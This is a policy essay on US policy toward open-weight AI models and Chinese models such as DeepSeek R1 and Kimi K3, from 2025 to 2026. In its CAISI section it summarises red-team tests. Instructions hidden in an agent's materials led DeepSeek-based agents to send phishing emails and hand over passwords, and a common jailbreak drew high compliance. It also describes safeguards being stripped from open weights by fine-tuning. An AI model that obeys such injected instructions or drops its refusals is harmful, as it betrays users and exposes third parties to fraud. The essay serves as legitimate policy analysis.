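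That bill applied to the DeepSeek application and any successor "application or service" from High-Flyer or its subsidiaries. It might not have covered an agency that ran R1's weights on its own machines or used a copy hosted by an American company. The distinction matters because the app sends users' data to China, while a downloaded model sends nothing to its developer unless somebody sets it up that way.

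The House Select Committee on China blurred the distinction between DeepSeek's online services and its model weights in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report published on 16 April. The committee found that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company, shaped its answers to fit Communist Party propaganda, had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation, and appeared to run on Nvidia chips. The finding about data concerns the app and website, but the one about propaganda also applies to the weights, although people who hold them can retrain the model. In February, the American company Perplexity had published a version of R1 retrained to answer questions China censors.

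The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), states that DeepSeek manipulated more than 85 percent of its responses to suppress content on subjects such as democracy and Taiwan. That figure presumably covers only questions on those subjects, not everything users ask. The committee's figure of 60,000 Nvidia chips came from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, as Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses 'Profound' Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025) reported. It is an estimate of DeepSeek's total stock, so it doesn't show how many chips the company acquired illegally. The committee asked Nvidia for its customer records from 11 Asian countries. Nvidia, which had a large Chinese market to protect, replied that it followed the government's directions "to the letter".

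The committee recommended stronger export controls and a ban on federal purchases of Chinese AI models. Later bills followed the broader approach. In May Senators Bill Cassidy, a Republican, and Jacky Rosen, a Democrat, proposed barring federal contractors from using DeepSeek to fulfil their contracts. On 25 June members of both parties and both houses announced the No Adversarial AI Act. According to the law firm Akin Gump (2025), it would create a public list of AI developed by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and restrict federal agencies from using it. Because the bill covered any AI that a listed country produced, it could apply to downloaded weights as well as apps. None of these bills would have restricted the release of American models.

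### Competing with American open models

Meta argued for competition almost immediately. On 29 January Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the world would settle on an open-source standard and that "for our own national advantage" it should be an American one. Meta published the best-known American open models, so its own would have been the most likely choice.

Trump had ordered his staff on 23 January to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The White House invited public comments from 6 February to 15 March and received more than 10,000. Meta argued in its submission that open models were essential to beating China, and that export controls on them would leave their development to Chinese companies. Hugging Face, whose business depends on hosting open models, asked for public investment in open research and argued that small, efficient open models could match much larger closed ones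 on some tasks.

OpenAI's position had begun to change. On 31 January Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in an online discussion that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, though not all of his colleagues agreed. In a March submission to the White House, OpenAI warned that America's lead over China was narrowing, described DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled, and proposed that the United States and its closest partners ban Chinese models that threaten privacy and security. Such a ban would have removed a much cheaper competitor. Two weeks later Altman announced that OpenAI would publish its first open-weight language model since 2019. OpenAI delayed the model twice and had still not released it when the White House published its plan on 23 July.

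Anthropic, which sold only closed models, was the most sceptical large developer. Amodei said in February that DeepSeek's model had done "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" at withholding dangerous information about biological weapons. In its submission, Anthropic cited R1's answers to such questions as a reason for the government to test powerful models, foreign and domestic, for security risks. It also asked for tighter chip controls, but not for a ban on open weights. By then, a ban on American releases would not have stopped people from using R1.

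Universities also had reasons to favour openness and stood to gain from the policy, because they depend on federal money and on models they can inspect. In testimony to Congress about DeepSeek, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich argued that open academic research was critical to keeping the United States competitive.

### Holding both views

A person could consistently support both the bans on Chinese models and the campaign for American open models, because the bans concerned what Americans, and mostly the government, could use, while the campaign concerned what American companies could publish. They could want federal agencies to avoid DeepSeek and the rest of the world to have a good American alternative to it. OpenAI asked for a ban on some Chinese models in March and promised an open model the same month. Besides its procurement ban and export controls, the House committee recommended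 that federal agencies "promote AI innovation and adoption", according to a summary by Mintz (2025), another law firm.

Hawley's bill, S. 321, was the exception. It would have banned exporting any AI technology to China and, unlike existing export rules, did not exempt published software, so an American company could have broken the law by posting weights online. Read that way, the bill would have kept Chinese models out of the United States and also stopped American companies from publishing the open models meant to compete with them.

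## The 2025 Action Plan and how its policy has held up

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Only a few sentences of argument and five recommended actions concern open models, and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces them in full.

The argument begins with practical benefits. Startups can build on an open model without depending on the company that made it. Businesses and governments can run one themselves when their data is too sensitive to send to a vendor. Academics often need access to a model's training data as well as its weights to run rigorous experiments.

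The White House wanted the United States to have "leading open models founded on American values". It reasoned that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, and that this gave them "geostrategic value". The Action Plan left the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer" and said the government should create a supportive environment. As a statement of policy, the plan did not bind Congress or a later president.

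The five actions were to:

- develop a financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics could buy it without signing long contracts with the big cloud companies;
- work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models and data through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared federal facility;
- prepare the NAIRR to run permanently;
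- publish a new national plan for AI research;
- have NTIA bring interested parties together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

Only the last action mentions open models. Cheaper computing power would also help a startup that keeps its weights closed, and the NAIRR pilot dates from the Biden administration. The plan did not commit a sum of money to any of the five. FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide ‘geostrategic value,’ Trump AI plan says* (2025) pointed out that the White House also did not encourage federal agencies to use open models. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, had suggested in 2023 that government purchasing could give open technology a market, which had been hard to find. Whitney McNamara of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies thought the plan was the wrong place to prescribe what agencies use, because proprietary software suits many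 jobs.

NTIA's 2024 report already contained most of the Action Plan's strategic argument. But NTIA had chosen to monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting releases, while the White House chose to promote open models. *The White House's plan for open models*, a commentary in the Interconnects newsletter, describes the NTIA report as fairly positive about open models but much less able to set an agenda.

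The open-model section also leaves out the risks, such as users' ability to remove safeguards, and does not suggest a point at which a model might be too dangerous to publish. The White House dealt with dangerous capabilities elsewhere in the plan, through testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body.

The White House told CAISI to study frontier models from China for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. This instruction appears in the plan's section on free speech, just before the one on open models. In a later passage, the White House also told CAISI to examine security flaws, including hidden backdoors, and how much Americans were using foreign systems.

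### Who supported the policy

Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some members of the administration worried about China benefiting from knowledge the United States shared, and that American startups' use of DeepSeek had disturbed officials. The first worry is a reason to publish less, but the second is a reason to publish something better than DeepSeek.

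Evidence of bipartisan support is mixed. Biden's Commerce Department had listed many of the same benefits, and in March 2025 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Don Beyer introduced a House bill to make the NAIRR permanent. But the bill that most closely follows the plan's section on open models looks like a Republican project. Gabe Evans, a Republican from Colorado, wrote the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to identify and help remove barriers to adopting American open models. The department would also assess models from foreign adversaries and publish how they compare with American models in cost, performance and adoption.

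A House subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September 2026 and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, according to an announcement from Rep. Gabe Evans' office, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The announcement names no Democratic supporter. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026), an entry on a bill-tracking site, lists the bill as still in committee and its support as Republican.

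The bill covers models that "U.S. persons" develop and make available, and excludes models from companies controlled by adversary countries. Evans's summary doesn't make clear whether a Chinese model retrained by an American company would qualify, although retraining one is among the cheapest ways for an American startup to produce a good open model.

Democrats and Republicans have cooperated more readily on guarding against China. The House China committee's leaders from both parties presented its 2025 report on DeepSeek. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 members of both parties proposed a bill to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, write guidance to help companies stop foreign distillation. The bill would protect closed models, and politicians can support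 it without having any view on open ones.

### American releases after the plan

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its long-delayed open-weight model, on 5 August 2025, in two sizes and under a permissive licence. It had promised the model in March, before the plan came out, so the plan did not prompt the decision.

Before the release, OpenAI's researchers tried to estimate what a malicious user could do with the weights, a test described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They removed the model's tendency to refuse and trained it to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats and at hacking challenges. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its own threshold for high risk. It might have added slightly to what people could already do in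 biology with other open models. This was close to the marginal-risk test that NTIA had proposed, though OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release.

Meta, meanwhile, was becoming more cautious about releasing open models. A week after the plan appeared, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The plan endorsed the argument for open models that he had made to investors in January, but it gave the government no way to hold Meta to that position.

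In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia together committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, to build fully open models for science. About half came from the government. In October the startup Reflection AI raised $2 billion from Nvidia and other investors to build open models that could compete with DeepSeek's.

### What CAISI found in DeepSeek

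CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models at the end of September 2025. It downloaded the weights of three DeepSeek models, including R1, and ran them on its own machines. It then compared them with four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that the government had built with partners.

CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. It also found that GPT-5-mini cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. But GPT-5-mini is a closed model, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether American open models were good value.

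The larger differences were in security. CAISI gave models tasks as agents in a simulated environment and hid hostile instructions in the material they worked on. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow these instructions, which included sending phishing emails and handing over passwords. CAISI also made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

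The hijacking result matters more for open weights than the jailbreak result. A company that downloads a model wants it to resist hijacking and has no reason to remove that protection, so an American model with better resistance would make its users safer. Resistance to jailbreaks protects other people from the user, and a malicious user who has the weights can remove it with further training.

### Kimi K3 and the dispute of July 2026

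Kimi K3 was the first severe test of the policy. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model in mid-July 2026, and within days senior officials accused Moonshot of theft.

On 21 July Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reported that he said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Such traces could show that a model had learned from American models' outputs but, as in DeepSeek's case, could not show how its developer got those outputs.

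The next day, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged more specifically that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's closed model Fable on a large scale, using a platform it had built to avoid detection. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) identified the model as Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful.

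Kratsios also accused Moonshot of getting around export controls. He said it had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American companies may not sell to Chinese firms, and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House*). It is therefore uncertain whether Moonshot trained K3 on them. If it did, the weakness was in controlling chips in third countries. Fourteen months earlier, the Trump administration had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many advanced chips could go to countries such as Thailand.

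Neither accusation involved an American open model. As with R1, a ban on publishing American weights would not have stopped what Moonshot allegedly did.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed with the direction officials were taking. He said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models from any country, and it has long wanted more access to the Chinese market. But the Action Plan's own commercial reasoning also supports his position, since a Chinese open model frees a startup from depending on a closed vendor just as an American one does.

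Fedasiuk argued for punishing fraud but allowing distillation. Every AI laboratory uses distillation, he wrote, and American ones distil both their own models and Chinese open ones. A ban would be impossible to enforce because any paying customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He also thought Washington overestimated how much distillation contributed to Chinese progress. By his account, R1's efficiency came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, and Moonshot had worked out for itself how to make many agents cooperate. Stopping distillation would therefore only slow Chinese laboratories. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) gave distillation more importance in November, reporting that its spread could undercut the limits on chip sales. The two views are compatible if distillation saves computing power but doesn't replace research.

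On 24 July more than 200 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia but not Anthropic, signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories accepted that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they opposed prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked for more public computing resources and no "premature restrictions". They also wanted policymakers to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful extraction, which is close to Fedasiuk's position.

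The letter doesn't mention China, so its signatories could agree on open weights in general without saying whether Americans should be free to use Chinese open-weight models. Two House committees were already investigating one signatory, DoorDash, for using them.

### Sanctions, lists and procurement

Besides imposing Treasury sanctions, officials and legislators could limit Chinese models by putting their developers on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations to which American exports need a licence. They could also keep the models out of government contracts and critical infrastructure, or try to ban them from the country. By mid-October the administration had put no company on the Entity List over distillation and had issued no general policy on the practice, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Anthropic had meanwhile changed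 its own service, for example by stopping users from editing the record of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract a model's reasoning.

The Entity List is a poor tool for stopping Americans from using an open model, because it restricts what they may send to a company, and they download the weights from the company for free. The Chinese developer Zhipu was already on the list when it released a model in 2026 that NIST judged the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. Treasury sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to pay Moonshot for services, but it is less clear that they would cover a free download from an American website.

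The House Foreign Affairs Committee also approved a bill against extraction in April, before K3 appeared. Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) describes the bill as protecting closed-source, American-owned models and lists no later action.

The administration still supported American open models. In September, Bessent told Congress that the country needed more of them to compete with China, and complained in the same testimony that Chinese firms were distilling closed American models (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). However, the White House's national security technology strategy of August 2026 named 15 critical areas, and Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of open weights or open-source software in its 24 pages. This omission is weak evidence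 of a change of mind, because the strategy lists fields of technology, and open release is a way of distributing technology. The White House also said that its lists were not comprehensive.

On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of the House's homeland security and China committees concluded more harshly that the country had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wanted (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The White House had set out to ensure there was one sixteen months earlier. The chairmen had spent seven months examining why American companies use Chinese open models, focusing on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They had also asked whether American strategy left companies to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying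 to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

The chairmen compared Chinese models to the cheap Huawei equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. They noted that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. The comparison is imperfect because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, although it may not get a better version. But a model is also harder to trace than a radio mast, because developers adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

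Their 12 recommendations included an American open-weight initiative, an inventory of the AI components in products, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

### The capability gap and the problem of safeguards

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Chinese. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated from general benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. These figures exclude the stronger models that companies have not released.

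In 2024, NTIA hoped the government could use the best closed models to anticipate what open models would soon be able to do. It still can, but with little lead time. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House chairmen wrote that anyone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cited breaches at several South Korean banks that autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

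The chairmen used these facts to argue for an American alternative, which is a good answer to some of the dangers they described. American companies would not have to worry about censorship, a change of licence or hidden behaviour that Beijing might have wanted. But a criminal could remove the same ability from an American model just as cheaply. The signatories of the July letter were right that capable models also help defenders, though a bank could get that help from a closed model whose developer checks its customers.

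The danger an American release adds depends on what people can already download. While American open models trail Chinese ones by about three months, a new one adds little that an attacker doesn't already have, and the case for publishing it is strong. But the Action Plan called for *leading* open models. If an American company builds one, it will offer something no other open model does, and criminals will be able to download it too.
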